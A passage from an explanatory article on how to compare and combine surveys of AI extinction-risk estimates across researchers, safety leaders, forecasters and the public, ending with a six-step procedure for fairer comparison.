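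None of these results is the correct one, because the four groups together don't represent any population that someone might want to describe. Pooling the latest surveys would have the same problem. If ESPAI's 1,489 answers were combined with those of the 59 safety leaders and 89 superforecasters, researchers would make up 91% of the pool, and its median would be close to theirs. Averaging the three groups' medians gives about 12%, but that figure doesn't answer any question the respondents were asked.

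A small cluster of respondents can also shift the mean within a single survey. Omni reports that in Svenska Dagbladet's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, the highest estimates came from three mathematics professors at one university, Chalmers in Gothenburg, who put the risk before 2050 at 60% to 80%. If everyone else had averaged 5%, those three would have raised the mean to about 9%.

### A procedure for a better comparison

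An organiser who wanted to compare the groups properly could work through these steps:

1. Decide what the answer is for, and choose the groups accordingly. To find out whether people who work on AI are worried, survey published researchers and random samples of company staff. To learn what risk the public would accept, survey a representative sample of the public. To estimate the risk itself, include several kinds of specialist and some forecasters, because no group knows about every premise.
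2. Ask every group the same questions in the same month. ESPAI's general question is a sensible starting point, since researchers have answered it in several rounds. Add a question about extinction alone. Use the same deadline and answer format for everyone, and give a random part of each group the "1 in X" version.
3. Decide in advance where to count people who belong to two groups. Müller and Bostrom counted such a person's answer once in each group, which gives that person extra influence on the total.
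4. Report each group separately, with its size, response rate, median, mean and quartiles, and the share of people who declined to give a number. Keep the group's name attached to the figure. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction by AI at roughly 3%, but that was only the AI experts' median.
5. Publish the individual answers, without names, so that other people can combine them differently. Tom Adamczewski did this kind of work on the 2023 ESPAI, and *reanalyzing the 2023 expert survey on progress in ai* describes the open-source code he released for it.
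6. Combine the groups only if a decision needs one number. Choose the method and weights before seeing the answers, then show the result under at least two other choices. If the policy would change depending on whether the groups count equally or by size, give the decision-maker the separate estimates.
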